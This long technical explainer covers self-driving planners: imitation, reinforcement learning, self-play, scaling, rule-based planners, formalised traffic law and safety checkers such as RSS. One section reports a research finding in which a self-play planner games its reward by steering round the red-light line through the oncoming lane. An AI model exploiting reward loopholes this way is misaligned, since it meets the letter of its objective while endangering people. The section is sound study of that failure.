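The most direct remedy for compounding errors is to train the planner on situations that its own driving creates. One method, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), lets the learner drive and asks an expert what it would have done at each point the learner reached. Rowe and colleagues write the objective as minimising the average of

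L(student(S), expert(S)),

where L measures the disagreement and S ranges over the situations that the student itself reaches. In ordinary imitation, S ranges over the situations that the human reached.

Human experts can't say what to do in billions of simulated moments, so Rowe and colleagues first train an artificial expert on exact positions and speeds, then use it to teach a second network that works from images. Their simulator draws vehicles as plain boxes, so it can run 50,000 vehicle-steps a second on one graphics chip. They then retrain only the perception part on real camera images, so that the driving skills carry over.

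The artificial expert is trained by reinforcement learning. The planner tries actions in a simulator and receives a reward, a number that engineers define, and training makes the actions that lead to a higher total reward more likely. This method doesn't need recordings of correct driving, and the planner learns to recover from its own mistakes, which recorded driving gives it little chance to practice.

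*DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from the carmaker Xiaomi, gives a full recipe. At each step its planner receives

reward = penalties for serious events + bonus for reaching the goal + (q1 × q2 × … × q6) / 110.

The six q values run from 0 to 1 and measure safety, compliance with the rules and comfort. Because the formula multiplies them, this term is zero if any one of them is zero, however smooth the ride is. The 110 is the number of steps in a practice drive, which lasts 22 seconds. A serious event ends the drive, so no further reward can be earned.

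Xiaomi's planner started with random weights and never trained to imitate a human. Recorded drives supplied only the navigation goals and about 920,000 starting scenes. The simulator ran up to 196,608 scenes in parallel on 96 graphics chips, and training took about 21 hours. On the nuPlan benchmark, the planner outscored a replay of the human's own driving, whether or not the other traffic reacted. This is good evidence that a learned planner's simulated performance isn't limited to what it could achieve by copying humans, though nuPlan scores many of the same qualities that the planner was rewarded for in training.

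Reinforcement learning can also build on imitation. In 2023 researchers from Waymo and elsewhere published *Imitation Is Not Enough*, which added a simple reward for avoiding collisions and staying on the road to the usual imitation loss. The biggest improvement over imitation alone came in the hardest scenarios, which the recordings covered poorly. By August 2026 Waymo was describing simulation with reactive traffic as critical, partly because it makes reinforcement learning possible. The company also has an AI model, the Critic, that looks for bad driving in its road miles and tens of billions of simulated miles.

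### Self-play

A simulator needs other road users. Recorded ones don't react to the planner, and ones that follow simple formulas react in the same few ways. In self-play, copies of the planner control the other road users, so they improve as it does.

The best-known test is *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), by Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple. Their simulator, Gigaflow, randomly stretches, skews and flips eight road maps with a total of 136 km of drivable lanes. It places up to 150 road users on a map and sends each to random destinations. One network with six million parameters controls every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian.

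Each road user earns reward for reaching its goal, avoiding collisions and keeping to its lane, and is penalized for running red lights or stop signs and for harsh movements. The weights on these rewards and penalties vary at random, so some drivers are cautious and a few will drive against the traffic. The network receives the weights of the road user it is controlling but not those of the others, so it has to cope with drivers whose behavior it can't predict from their weights. The training software also discards up to 80% of the experience, mostly uneventful driving, and concentrates training on moments when an action turned out clearly better or worse than expected.

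A full training run covers 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, and takes less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics chips. The team puts the cost at under $5 per million km, which comes to less than $8,000 for the run. Some skills appeared late in training. In a test where a blocked motorway squeezed several lanes into one, cars sometimes merged from the far lane after ten billion steps of experience, but it took a hundred billion for all of them to do so reliably.

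Without further training, the planner beat the previous best results on three simulated benchmarks. In a long simulation where all road users were set to put safety first, it averaged 3 million km between incidents. The paper compares this with about 829,000 km per police-reported crash for American drivers, and one crash per 24,800 km in a study of San Francisco. The comparison favors the planner because it shared the simulated roads only with careful copies of itself, while human drivers also get hit by drunk and distracted drivers.

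The benchmark collisions are more informative because other software controlled the traffic. The team examined all 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios built from Waymo's recordings and judged that its planner could have avoided five. It attributed the rest to problems with the benchmark, such as scenarios that began with two road users already overlapping. The team was grading its own planner, but it published videos of every case.

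Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say they worked only in simulation and left out most of perception. *TerraZero* (2026) adds that Gigaflow's scenes had no construction zones, clusters of crashed vehicles or jaywalkers. Such events are typical of the long tail, so the 1.6 billion simulated kilometres overstate Gigaflow's exposure to it. The distance may also have been more than some tests require. *CaRL* (2025) came close to Gigaflow's score on nuPlan with a thousandth of the experience, using reinforcement learning without self-play.

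### When the planner learns the wrong conventions

Rewards, like hand-written rules, can fail to cover some situations. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried to follow Gigaflow's approach on a map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to run a real car. Their simulator represented a red light as a line across the lane entering the junction, and a car lost reward for crossing it. One planner sometimes swung into the oncoming lane, drove round the end of the line and went through on red. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the team inspected. Most of the others occurred because the training and test simulators defined running a red light differently.

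The researchers also set up 63 encounters at junctions between a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a stop line. No cars crashed, but in 59% of the encounters the car on the main road gave way. Hiding the stop lines changed the outcome in only one encounter. Two copies of the same planner can avoid each other by following any convention they share, but a human driver on the side road would expect to give way.

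The Tartu planners were a tenth of the size of Gigaflow's. The one in the priority test had trained on 57 years of driving, compared with Gigaflow's 9,500, and the team had deliberately set no penalty for crossing stop lines. The experiment therefore doesn't refute the Apple study, but it does show that engineers who train planners by reward still have to foresee loopholes. They can close the red-light loophole with a penalty for driving through the junction on red. Yielding is harder to enforce because the researchers have not found a general way to compute whether a car yielded at a stop line. Writing a rule for yielding would be difficult for the same reason.

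Human data can supply the missing conventions, and a little seems to be enough. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) first train a small model to imitate 30 minutes or more of recorded human driving. During self-play, they then penalize the planner in proportion to how far its action probabilities differ from the imitation model's. The reward itself is only +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road, whereas Apple's team had tuned nine reward terms.

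The researchers tested the planners on 10,000 unseen scenes among replayed human traffic:

| Training | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Reached the goal without either a collision or leaving the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| Self-play with 30 minutes of human driving | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| Self-play with 3 hours of human driving | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |

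Human data cut at-fault collisions by about two-thirds, but the planners left the road more often, so the overall success rate hardly changed. A strong imitation planner had an at-fault collision rate of 1.6% after training on about 52 days of driving, and 12.5% after only 30 minutes. Self-play therefore greatly reduces the need for human data. The replayed traffic couldn't react to the car, though, so these scenes don't show how well the planners would negotiate with people.

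Moving such planners to real roads is still difficult. *Sim2Real-AD* (2026) says most planners from simulators depend on exact overhead views that real cars don't have and on steering and braking commands suited to the simulator's physics. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) warns that planners trained by self-play often adapt too closely to their own driving behavior. Xiaomi's team nevertheless chose self-play for its real-world deployment, arguing that replayed and rule-based traffic doesn't respond as real drivers do.

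### Planners that propose several trajectories

Imitation also has difficulty when several actions are reasonable. Suppose a fallen branch lies in the middle of a wide road, and half the recorded drivers passed two metres to its left and half two metres to its right. A network that outputs one trajectory and minimises its squared distance from the recordings will learn the average path, which runs straight over the branch.

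Generative planners avoid this by learning to produce samples from the range of things that drivers do. One type uses flow matching. Let x be a recorded trajectory and z a random scribble of the same length. For a number s between 0 and 1, training mixes the two into a point

(1 − s) × z + s × x

and asks the network for the direction from scribble to trajectory, x − z. The loss is the squared error in that direction. In the car, the planner starts from a fresh scribble and takes several small steps in the directions that the network gives. The first steps point roughly towards the average of the options, but the scribble soon lies nearer to one side of the branch, and from there the directions lead round that side. Another scribble may end up on the other side. Diffusion planners work similarly, except that their networks learn to strip random noise from a trajectory a little at a time.

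Some planners use simpler ways to generate several candidates. Xiaomi's camera-based planner outputs 64 trajectories at once, and training corrects only the one closest to the target, so the other 63 can specialise in different manoeuvres.

A planner that generates several candidate trajectories needs a way to choose one. In its scaling study, Waymo drew 128 trajectories from the network and took the one with the smallest average distance from the others, with a bonus for progress. This method favors trajectories that resemble the others, so it can discard a rare but correct one. Xiaomi's planner uses a second network to predict how each candidate will score for collisions, progress and comfort. According to Ghosh and colleagues, Diffusion Planner and Flow Planner pass their candidates to written scoring rules, which makes them hybrid systems.

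Both of these planners still learn from recordings, so proposing several trajectories doesn't by itself fix compounding errors. Ghosh and colleagues report that pure imitation planners, including Diffusion Planner, often adhere poorly to safety limits in closed-loop tests.

### What more data and computing power buy

Baniodeh and colleagues at Waymo tested whether larger networks and more data eventually stop helping. They trained 84 networks, with 900,000 to 118 million parameters, using amounts of computation that varied more than a hundredfold. The loss, a measure of error, fell steadily along a power law, so each tenfold increase in computation cut it by about the same proportion. The best way to use ten times more computation was to make the network about 4.3 times larger and the number of training examples about 2.8 times larger. For the same amount of training computation, the best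 driving networks were about 50 times smaller than language models, small enough to be practical in a car.

The team then checked whether a lower loss meant better driving. They retrained each network briefly to plan for one car along a given route, and ran it through 30-second simulated scenarios alongside recorded traffic and learned drivers. A scenario counted as a failure if the car collided or travelled a much longer or shorter distance than the human had. The number of failures also fell as the training budget grew.

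The Waymo study's result is the strongest evidence against the claim that learning had reached its limit. The study kept the planner's design fixed and changed only the scale, whereas earlier studies that found a mismatch between open-loop and closed-loop scores had compared planners of different designs.

The failure total is not a direct measure of safety, however, because it counts cars that drove too slowly as well as cars that crashed. The study was done entirely in simulation, with a clean list of objects in place of raw sensor data. The researchers caution that their range of budgets is too narrow to establish a power law for the driving results. They also had only 5.6 million miles of recordings. In the simple long-tail model, a fleet that has driven that far has still not met about 57% of the events that each occur once per 10 million miles. The study therefore shows that scale improves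 driving in fairly common situations, but it provides little evidence about very rare ones.

The results also suggest that the loss may have a floor. A power law plus a constant fitted the loss better than a power law alone, and the team used the same form for the closed-loop failures. Some of the constant may come from human unpredictability. When two drivers face the same gap in traffic, one may go and the other wait, and more data won't let the network predict which. This would limit how well a planner can copy people, but not necessarily how safely it drives. The researchers mainly suspect their data, because many examples overlapped and the object lists left out much of what a driver can see.

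Even if the failure rate has no floor, reducing it along a power law can be expensive. If each tenfold increase in computing power removed a fifth of the failures (an invented figure), halving them would take about a thousand times as much computing power. A company could run out of money while its system was still improving. This is consistent with Seltz-Axmacher's complaint about costs, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that the method can't work.

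Later studies differ on how long planners keep improving with more training. In the 2026 study by Jeon and colleagues, an imitation planner improved little after about 20,000 scenes. At nine seconds each, those scenes add up to only about 50 hours of driving, compared with Waymo's 447,000 hours. This early plateau probably reflects the small model or the uneventful recordings. The study's reinforcement-learning planner had far fewer collisions but had nearly stopped improving by 10,000 scenes. Rowe and colleagues trained a planner against copies of itself and found that its performance kept rising in proportion to the amount of simulated experience.

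The choice of data also matters. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) summarises two other studies of planners that work from sensor data. One found roughly equal gains each time the data was multiplied by the same factor, and the other found a power law. Baniodeh and colleagues note that the planner in the second study, which used 30,000 hours of driving, improved markedly when the researchers raised the share of rare situations. Baniodeh and colleagues also found a cheap source of extra examples in the other vehicles that a test car observes. Training their network on ten miles of other road users' driving helped about as much as training it on two to three miles of demonstrations by the test car's own safety drivers.

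## How rule-based planners work and where they fail

Engineers can build a planner without recordings of human driving by writing rules for how the car should respond to its surroundings. Many such planners start from the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a car's acceleration according to its own speed and the car in front.

### The Intelligent Driver Model

The formula comes from traffic physics. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, used it to reproduce traffic jams on German motorways. It reads

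acceleration = a × [1 − (v / v₀)⁴ − (s* / s)²],

where s* is the gap the driver would like to have:

s* = s₀ + v × T + (v × Δv) / (2 × √(a × b)).

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| v | the car's own speed | 12 m/s |
| v₀ | the speed it would drive on an empty road | 15 m/s |
| Δv | closing speed (own speed minus the lead car's 10 m/s) | 2 m/s |
| s | actual gap, bumper to bumper | 30 m |
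| s₀ | minimum gap, kept even at a standstill | 2 m |
| T | time headway, the seconds of travel left to the car ahead | 1.5 s |
| a | maximum acceleration | 1 m/s² |
| b | comfortable braking | 1.5 m/s² |

Inside the square brackets, the 1 stands for full acceleration. The second term reduces it as the car nears its desired speed, and the third reduces it as the gap closes. In the example, the desired gap is

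s* = 2 + 12 × 1.5 + (12 × 2) / (2 × √1.5) = 2 + 18 + 9.8 = 29.8 m,

and the acceleration is

1 × [1 − (12/15)⁴ − (29.8/30)²] = 1 − 0.41 − 0.99 = −0.40 m/s².

The car therefore brakes gently. If the lead car were also doing 12 m/s, the desired gap would be only 20 metres, and the car would speed up at about 0.15 m/s². If the lead car stays at 10 m/s, the car behind eventually settles at the same speed, about 19 metres back.

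The formula also handles a stationary obstacle sensibly, braking lightly while there is plenty of room and harder than necessary when there is little. At 12 m/s, a car 96 metres from a stopped lorry needs to brake at 0.75 m/s² to stop in time. If the smaller terms are ignored, the formula brakes at the square of the needed rate divided by b, which is about 0.4 m/s². At 24 metres the needed rate is 3 m/s² and the formula gives 6 m/s². Treiber and colleagues call the model collision-free because of this behaviour, but the formula has no upper limit on braking. If a child steps out 8 metres ahead of a car doing 12 m/s, the formula gives about 96 m/s², roughly ten times gravity and more than any road car can achieve.

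The model also does not control steering. A planner that uses it has to get a path from another source, usually the middle of a lane on a detailed map, and the formula only sets the speed along that path.

### PDM-Closed, step by step

PDM-Closed wraps a small search around this formula. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, describe the steps:

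1. The planner searches the map for a sequence of lanes along the route and takes the line down the middle of them.
2. It forecasts that every other road user will keep its present speed and direction for eight seconds.
3. It runs the Intelligent Driver Model with five target speeds (20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the speed limit) along three lines (the middle of the lane, one metre to the left and one metre to the right). This gives 15 proposed trajectories, each four seconds long.
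4. It simulates how the car would move if its controller tried to follow each proposal, because a car never follows a drawn path exactly.
5. It scores each simulated drive.
6. It picks the proposal with the highest score and extends it to eight seconds. If it expects even this one to end in a collision within two seconds, it brakes instead.

The 15 proposals solve a tuning problem. The team found that with a single target speed, the car drove too aggressively in some scenes and too slowly in others.

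The scoring closely follows nuPlan's. According to Ghosh and colleagues, the planner takes a weighted sum of five qualities (time to collision, driving direction, speed, progress and comfort). It then multiplies the sum by penalties for colliding, leaving the road and failing to make progress, so a smooth ride can't make up for hitting a cyclist.

The forecast is crude, but the planner depends on it. Removing it lowered the closed-loop score from 92 to 86, more than removing either the sideways offsets or the range of speeds did.

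The emergency brake is weaker than the description suggests. According to Le Large and colleagues, it works only below 5 m/s (about 11 mph) and brakes at 4.05 m/s², which nuPlan counts as the limit of comfortable driving. It would not have switched on at 17 mph, the speed of the Waymo car that hit the child in Santa Monica, so a car using this planner would have had to rely on the braking in the planner's 15 proposals.

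### What engineers gain from rules

The first advantage of rule-based planners is that an engineer can trace their decisions. If PDM-Closed stops behind a parked van, an engineer can print the 15 scores and see, for example, that the trajectories one metre to the left lost points because they would still have clipped the van. Jeon and colleagues needed extra classifiers to get even an indication of what led to a neural network's decision.

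Rules are also easier to change one at a time. German authorities suggest a headway of 1.8 seconds. If an engineer raises T from 1.5 to 1.8 seconds in the worked example, the car brakes at 0.65 m/s² instead of 0.40 m/s². Its driving on an empty road does not change, because T appears only in the desired gap.

Finally, an engineer can sometimes test a rule against a stated requirement for every case at once. Suppose the requirement is that a car following steadily must stay at least T seconds behind the car in front. In steady following, the model's gap is

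(s₀ + v × T) / √(1 − (v / v₀)⁴).

The square root is never more than 1, so the gap is never less than s₀ + v × T, and the requirement holds at every speed below v₀. No number of test drives could prove that. But the proof covers only steady following, not the moment when another car cuts in.

These advantages probably shrink as a planner grows. PDM-Closed's score adds up several weighted qualities, so an engineer who raises the weight on comfort to fix one scene may unintentionally change the proposal the planner chooses in others. Motional has made a similar complaint about hand-written rules.

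### Manoeuvres that are not on the list

PDM-Closed picks one of 15 proposals, all of which follow the same lane, so it can't change lanes. Dauner and colleagues left lane changes out because attempts often ended in collisions while the car was between lanes.

*Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark, interPlan, to expose such gaps. The researchers took 80 scenes from nuPlan and added parked cars, roadworks, crashed vehicles, pedestrians or a destination that required a lane change. PDM-Closed passed some obstacles by using its one-metre offset. It stopped in front of crashed cars and stayed there, and in 30 lane-change scenes it never reached the right lane. Of ten parked cars that it could pass only by using the oncoming lane, it got past one, when no traffic was coming the other way.

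Adding a rule for lane changes helped less than one might expect. The researchers combined the Intelligent Driver Model with MOBIL, an established rule that permits a lane change when the surrounding traffic makes it safe. The car then reached the right lane in 52% of the scenes, but it also had collisions. Some happened because the controller made the car swing from side to side during the lane change, and others because cars approaching from behind did not brake as the rule predicted.

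The learned planners in this test mostly did worse than the rule-based ones, so the test isn't evidence that learning would have avoided the problem. Fan and colleagues' learned planner also got stuck behind vehicles it couldn't overtake.

### Crude forecasts of other people

A constant-velocity forecast doesn't account for intentions. A pedestrian standing at a bus stop has a speed of zero, so PDM-Closed predicts she will still be standing there in eight seconds. Many human drivers would slow down a little, because people sometimes step into the road there.

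interPlan includes ten such scenes, and PDM-Closed did worse in them than the plain Intelligent Driver Model. Hallgarten and colleagues explain that it compares speeds over only two seconds, a figure that is hard to square with the four-second proposals in the 2023 paper. At 12 m/s a car covers 24 metres in two seconds, but it needs 48 metres to stop at a comfortable 1.5 m/s². In two scenes a collision was already unavoidable once the pedestrian came within those two seconds. In a third, the planner swerved past the pedestrians at high speed instead of waiting for them to cross.

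This weakness affects the critics' proposed solution. The rule "give way to pedestrians who are about to cross" is easy to write, but applying it requires predicting who is about to cross, and a learned model usually makes that prediction.

Like many learned planners, PDM-Closed also depends on detailed maps and on exact positions for everything around it, which the simulator supplies.

### Rules that conflict and rules that must bend

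Two reasonable rules can conflict. Suppose a van stops and fills the lane on a two-way street. One rule forbids driving on the wrong side, and another requires the car to make progress. In nuPlan's scoring, a serious breach of either can cut the result for the whole scene to zero. If every option scores zero, including waiting behind the van, the planner can't use the score to choose between them.

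When a parked car or crash site blocks the lane, a human driver checks for oncoming traffic, crosses the line and goes round. To test this, Hallgarten and colleagues had to switch off the penalty for driving against the traffic in those scenes, because a car that sensibly went round could otherwise have scored zero.

The usual remedy is to rank the rules, so that the car breaks a minor one when that is the only way to keep a more important one. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey, describes "rulebooks" that do this, for example by letting a car cross a line to avoid an obstacle. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) applies this idea to trajectory planning. "Lexicographic" means that the planner first minimises violations of the top rule and considers the next rule only to break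 ties.

Ranking the rules makes conflicts between them explicit, but someone still has to choose the order. "Never hit a person" clearly outranks "don't cross the line". It is less obvious whether a car should cross the line to give a cyclist more room, or how long it should wait behind a delivery van before crossing.

### RAD: replanning at every step

In March 2026, Ghosh and colleagues published RAD, a rule-based planner that loosens several of these limits. They began with a flaw in the code of PDM-Closed, which searches for its lanes only once, at the start of a drive. A programmer left a note beside that line to find further conditions for searching again. If the car drifts off course or something blocks the lane, all 15 proposals still follow the original path.

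RAD repeats the search at every time step, starting from the car's current position. It also considers more candidate trajectories by adding the lanes on either side, including oncoming ones, and applying the speeds and offsets to each. It adds typical manoeuvres, such as swerves, extracted by grouping similar human trajectories from nuPlan's recordings. Its score includes the straight-line distance to the destination, which favours trajectories that get the car past an obstacle over ones that wait. When RAD detects that the way is blocked, it reduces the penalties for driving against the traffic or leaving the marked driving area.

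Ghosh and colleagues tested some of these changes on two sets of scenes separate from their main tests. On ordinary nuPlan scenes, replanning raised the score from 92.75 to 93.92, and the extra manoeuvres and lanes raised it to 94.51. On interPlan scenes, the distance term added about six points and the relaxed penalties nearly three more. The team concludes that many scenes labelled "hard" are geometric problems that a planner can solve once it can change lanes. This seems right for interPlan, where a large share of the scenes need a lane change or a way round an obstacle. It suggests that PDM-Closed's failures came partly from what its designers left out, not from an inherent limit of rules.

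None of the changes that the team describes improves RAD's forecasts of other road users, which matter more once the car is allowed to enter the oncoming lane. The relaxed penalties also need a reliable test for when the way is blocked. A queue at a red light and a row of parked cars can look alike in a list of objects, and a car that mistakes the queue for parked cars might pull out to overtake it. Ghosh and colleagues don't expect better rules to solve cases that depend on social norms or unclear right of way, and they add a language model for those.

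RAD is also less purely hand-written than its label suggests, since some of its manoeuvres come from recorded human driving.

### Traffic law as formal logic

Rules like PDM-Closed's penalties only approximate traffic law. Some researchers have tried to write the law itself in a form a computer can check, partly because regulators ask for compliance. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires the system to obey the traffic rules of the country where it is driving.

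Most of this work uses temporal logic, which adds words such as "always", "until" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. A rule about red lights might become "always, if the light is red, the car does not enter the junction until the light is green". One version, signal temporal logic, also measures how far a car is within or outside a limit. If the law requires a gap of 20 metres, a car at 23 metres complies by 3 and a car at 15 metres fails by 5, so a planner can tell a slight violation from a serious one. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) instead turns traffic rules into timed automata, which are diagrams of states with clocks attached, and proposes running several rules side by side to find conflicts between them.

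Progress in translating traffic rules into a form machines can interpret has been slow. Legal scholars and computer scientists were already working on this in 1991, yet *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) found that nobody had produced a valid and consistent set of rules even for a limited area of operation, and offered one for German dual carriageways. In September 2026 researchers were still proposing translation methods, such as *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026), which turns traffic rules into Prolog, a logic-programming language.

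Working with a law firm and a carmaker, Westhofen, Stierand and colleagues found more than 160 rules in the German road traffic regulations that matter for motorway driving (in Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer, eds, 2023, *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms*). They formalised 111 of these rules, 62% of them (about 69) completely. Most of the rules they left out only define terms. They then built simulated scenes to check 26 rules. Rules for city streets would presumably be harder to formalise, because motorways have no pedestrians, crossings or parked cars.

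The team struggled mostly with defining terms. The 111 rules needed more than 600 terms, nearly 60 of which the team couldn't fully define. About half of these were deliberately vague legal concepts, such as "to endanger". For example, the rule on following distance requires that the gap "generally" be large enough for a driver to stop if the car in front brakes suddenly. The distance needed depends on the road surface, tyres and weather, which the team could define only in part.

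"Generally" was harder still, because it covers exceptions that the law doesn't list, such as driving in a convoy or pulling away after waiting in traffic. The researchers therefore wrote two versions of the rule. One detects only cars that are certainly complying, and the other detects only cars that are certainly in breach, which in their example means cars following too closely outside a convoy at more than 10 m/s. Neither version classifies a car that follows too closely at 8 m/s. A monitoring tool can leave such cases undecided, but a planner still has to choose what to do in them.

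Overtaking has similar problems. In the same volume, Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues formalise the overtaking rules of Queensland, Australia, which contain phrases such as "can safely overtake" and "clear view". They use a logic in which a general rule holds unless a stronger one defeats it. This logic handles exceptions well, but someone still has to specify how far a driver must be able to see for the view to be clear.

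Even a precisely worded rule can fail if lawyers and engineers understand its terms differently. Westhofen and colleagues give the example of "vehicle". A lawyer may include rail vehicles, while an engineer trains the perception system only on images of road vehicles. The car may then drive too close to a tram, even though the formal rule about keeping a distance from vehicles is correct.

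## Rule-based checks on a learned planner

A checker is useful because a list of things a car must never do can be much shorter than a set of rules for everything it should do. In *SafetyNet*, Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021) describe a checker they built at Woven Planet, a Toyota company. They argue that it is very hard to write a formula that balances comfort, safety and progress as a person would, and much easier to write limits, such as "don't hit an obstacle". Their system therefore lets a learned planner drive and uses hand-written rules only to overrule it. Tesla had the same difficulty with its older explicit code. According to Understanding AI, the company's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, said the code was easier to debug but that "codifying human values was really difficult".

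### Propose, check, fall back

SafetyNet's planner learned by imitating 300 hours of human driving in Palo Alto and San Francisco. It proposes a trajectory, and the checker tests it in three ways:

1. Physical limits: acceleration, braking, curvature and the rate of steering must stay within bounds that the team took from tests of the real car, usually tightened for comfort.
2. Traffic law: the trajectory must not run a red light or a stop sign, take another road user's right of way or leave the drivable surface.
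3. Collisions: the trajectory must not overlap the predicted positions of other road users, and it must keep a minimum distance, headway and time to collision (the time until impact if nobody changes speed).

If the learned planner's trajectory passes every test, the car follows it. If it fails any, the software generates alternatives along the lane. Some hold a speed, some keep a distance from the car in front, and some make an emergency stop. The software runs the same tests on these and picks the passing one closest to the planner's proposal. For example, when the planner tries to cut a corner, the car may take the corner wider.

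The team reviewed the planner's rejected trajectories by hand. Many cut corners. Others came too close to buses, apparently because the network treated all vehicles as about the same size. Near traffic lights, the planner sometimes failed to give way to oncoming cars. The team attributed this to the artificial disturbances it had added to the training data to teach the planner to recover from drift.

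The checker removed 95% of the planner's collisions in simulation, and the team then drove more than 150 miles in downtown San Francisco with safety drivers aboard. The fallback was in control for about 7.9% of the driving time, which is a lot for an emergency backup. Much of that time probably involved no imminent crash, since the checker also rejects jerky steering. The planner was also fairly crude, as it was trained on 300 hours of data, compared with 447,000 in Waymo's later scaling study.

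A fallback has to leave the car somewhere safe. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review, distinguishes systems that keep a car within safe limits while it continues its trip from systems that end the trip. A system that ends the trip has to reach a "minimal risk condition", such as a stop on the hard shoulder, within a limited time and without breaking a safety limit on the way. According to the review, the logic for handing control from one system to another can itself fail, and research on safety algorithms tends to neglect this. The Cruise taxi that dragged a pedestrian in 2023 did so during a fallback, when its software responded to the collision by pulling over.

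### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A checker also needs numerical limits, such as the minimum safe distance. The best-known proposal comes from Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) start from drivers' legal duty to take reasonable care not to harm others and turn it into five rules: don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on your right of way, be careful where you can't see well, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another. They call the result Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS.

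The rule about the car in front becomes a formula for the safe following distance. It assumes that the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it reasonably could, while the car behind speeds up for a moment before it reacts and then brakes only moderately. The gap must be large enough for both cars to stop without touching:

d = v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_r + ρ × a)² / (2 × b_min) − v_f² / (2 × b_max)

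If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| v_r | speed of the car behind | 15 m/s |
| v_f | speed of the car in front | 15 m/s |
| ρ | response time of the car behind | 0.5 s |
| a | most that the car behind might accelerate while it responds | 2 m/s² |
| b_min | least that the car behind will brake afterwards | 4 m/s² |
| b_max | most that the car in front might brake | 8 m/s² |

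The car behind travels 7.5 + 0.25 = 7.75 metres during its response time, by the end of which it could be doing 16 m/s. It then needs 16² / 8 = 32 metres to stop. The car in front needs only 15² / 16 = 14.1 metres. The safe distance is therefore

7.75 + 32 − 14.1 = 25.7 metres,

or about 1.7 seconds of travel at 15 m/s (34 mph).

The answer depends heavily on the two braking values, which are assumptions:

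| Front car brakes at most | Car behind brakes at least | Safe distance |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 21.0 m |
| 8 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 25.7 m |
| 10 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 28.5 m |
| no limit (stops dead) | 4 m/s² | 39.8 m |
| 8 m/s² | 3 m/s² | 36.4 m |
| 8 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 15.0 m |
| 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 9.7 m |

Cautious values make the proof apply to more real situations, but they also reduce the number of cars a road can carry. If every car is five metres long and keeps exactly the safe distance, a lane at 15 m/s carries about 1,760 cars an hour with the example's values and about 1,200 if drivers must allow for the car in front stopping instantly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to choose the values, which define what a driver is entitled to assume about other people.

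When the gap becomes too small, RSS allows the car to do anything during the response time except accelerate harder than a. After that, the car must brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped, and it may not set off while the gap is still unsafe.

The proof that this prevents rear-end collisions works by induction. The car starts with a safe gap. When the gap shrinks to the safe distance, the car still has just enough room for the required response, because the formula defines the distance that way. So the car doesn't crash before the gap is safe again or it has stopped, and the same argument applies the next time the gap closes. Other vehicles can't create contradictory limits, because the car calculates its permitted acceleration for each one separately and keeps to the lowest.

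SafetyNet's check has no such guarantee. In one simulated failure, the learned planner moved close to the line dividing the two directions of traffic, which the checker allowed. An oncoming vehicle then suddenly changed speed, and the fallback couldn't keep a comfortable distance from it. Each trajectory had passed the check when the car began to follow it, but together they had left the car with no good trajectory to switch to.

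For cars heading towards each other, RSS adds together their stopping distances. Two cars travelling at 15 m/s and braking at 4 m/s² need 79.5 metres between them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think the car on the wrong side of the road should have to brake harder. If the oncoming driver brakes at only 3 m/s², the distance rises to about 90 metres. This gives an idea of how much clear road a car needs before it passes a parked van. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) sets out formal safety theorems for cars following one another and cars meeting head-on.

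The proof was meant to reduce the amount of testing needed. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted a car a thousand times safer than a human driver, with one fatal accident per billion hours. Showing this by driving would take about 30 billion miles. With RSS, the planner's safety is argued mathematically, so only the sensors and perception software need statistical testing. They estimated that about 100,000 hours of recorded data would be enough, provided that separate sensing systems fail independently.

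### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo's taxis also have a checker, which comes after a much larger learned system. Waymo described the design in a December 2025 post. A network called the sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data over time and outputs objects, their attributes and learned vectors. It is built for speed. Understanding AI explains that engineers can test it separately because its list of objects is readable. A vision-language model, a network that handles both images and text, runs alongside it. Waymo trained this model using Google's Gemini and then adapted it to driving. It is slower but encodes much broader knowledge of the world. A third network, the world decoder, uses the output of the other two to predict what other road users will do, map the road and generate the car's trajectory. The networks that do this best are too big for a car's computer, so Waymo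 trains smaller ones to imitate them.

Waymo's AI-based validation layer then tests every trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo said in August 2026 that the layer uses techniques such as reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI. The layer is supposed to act as a "hard backstop" if a trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision.

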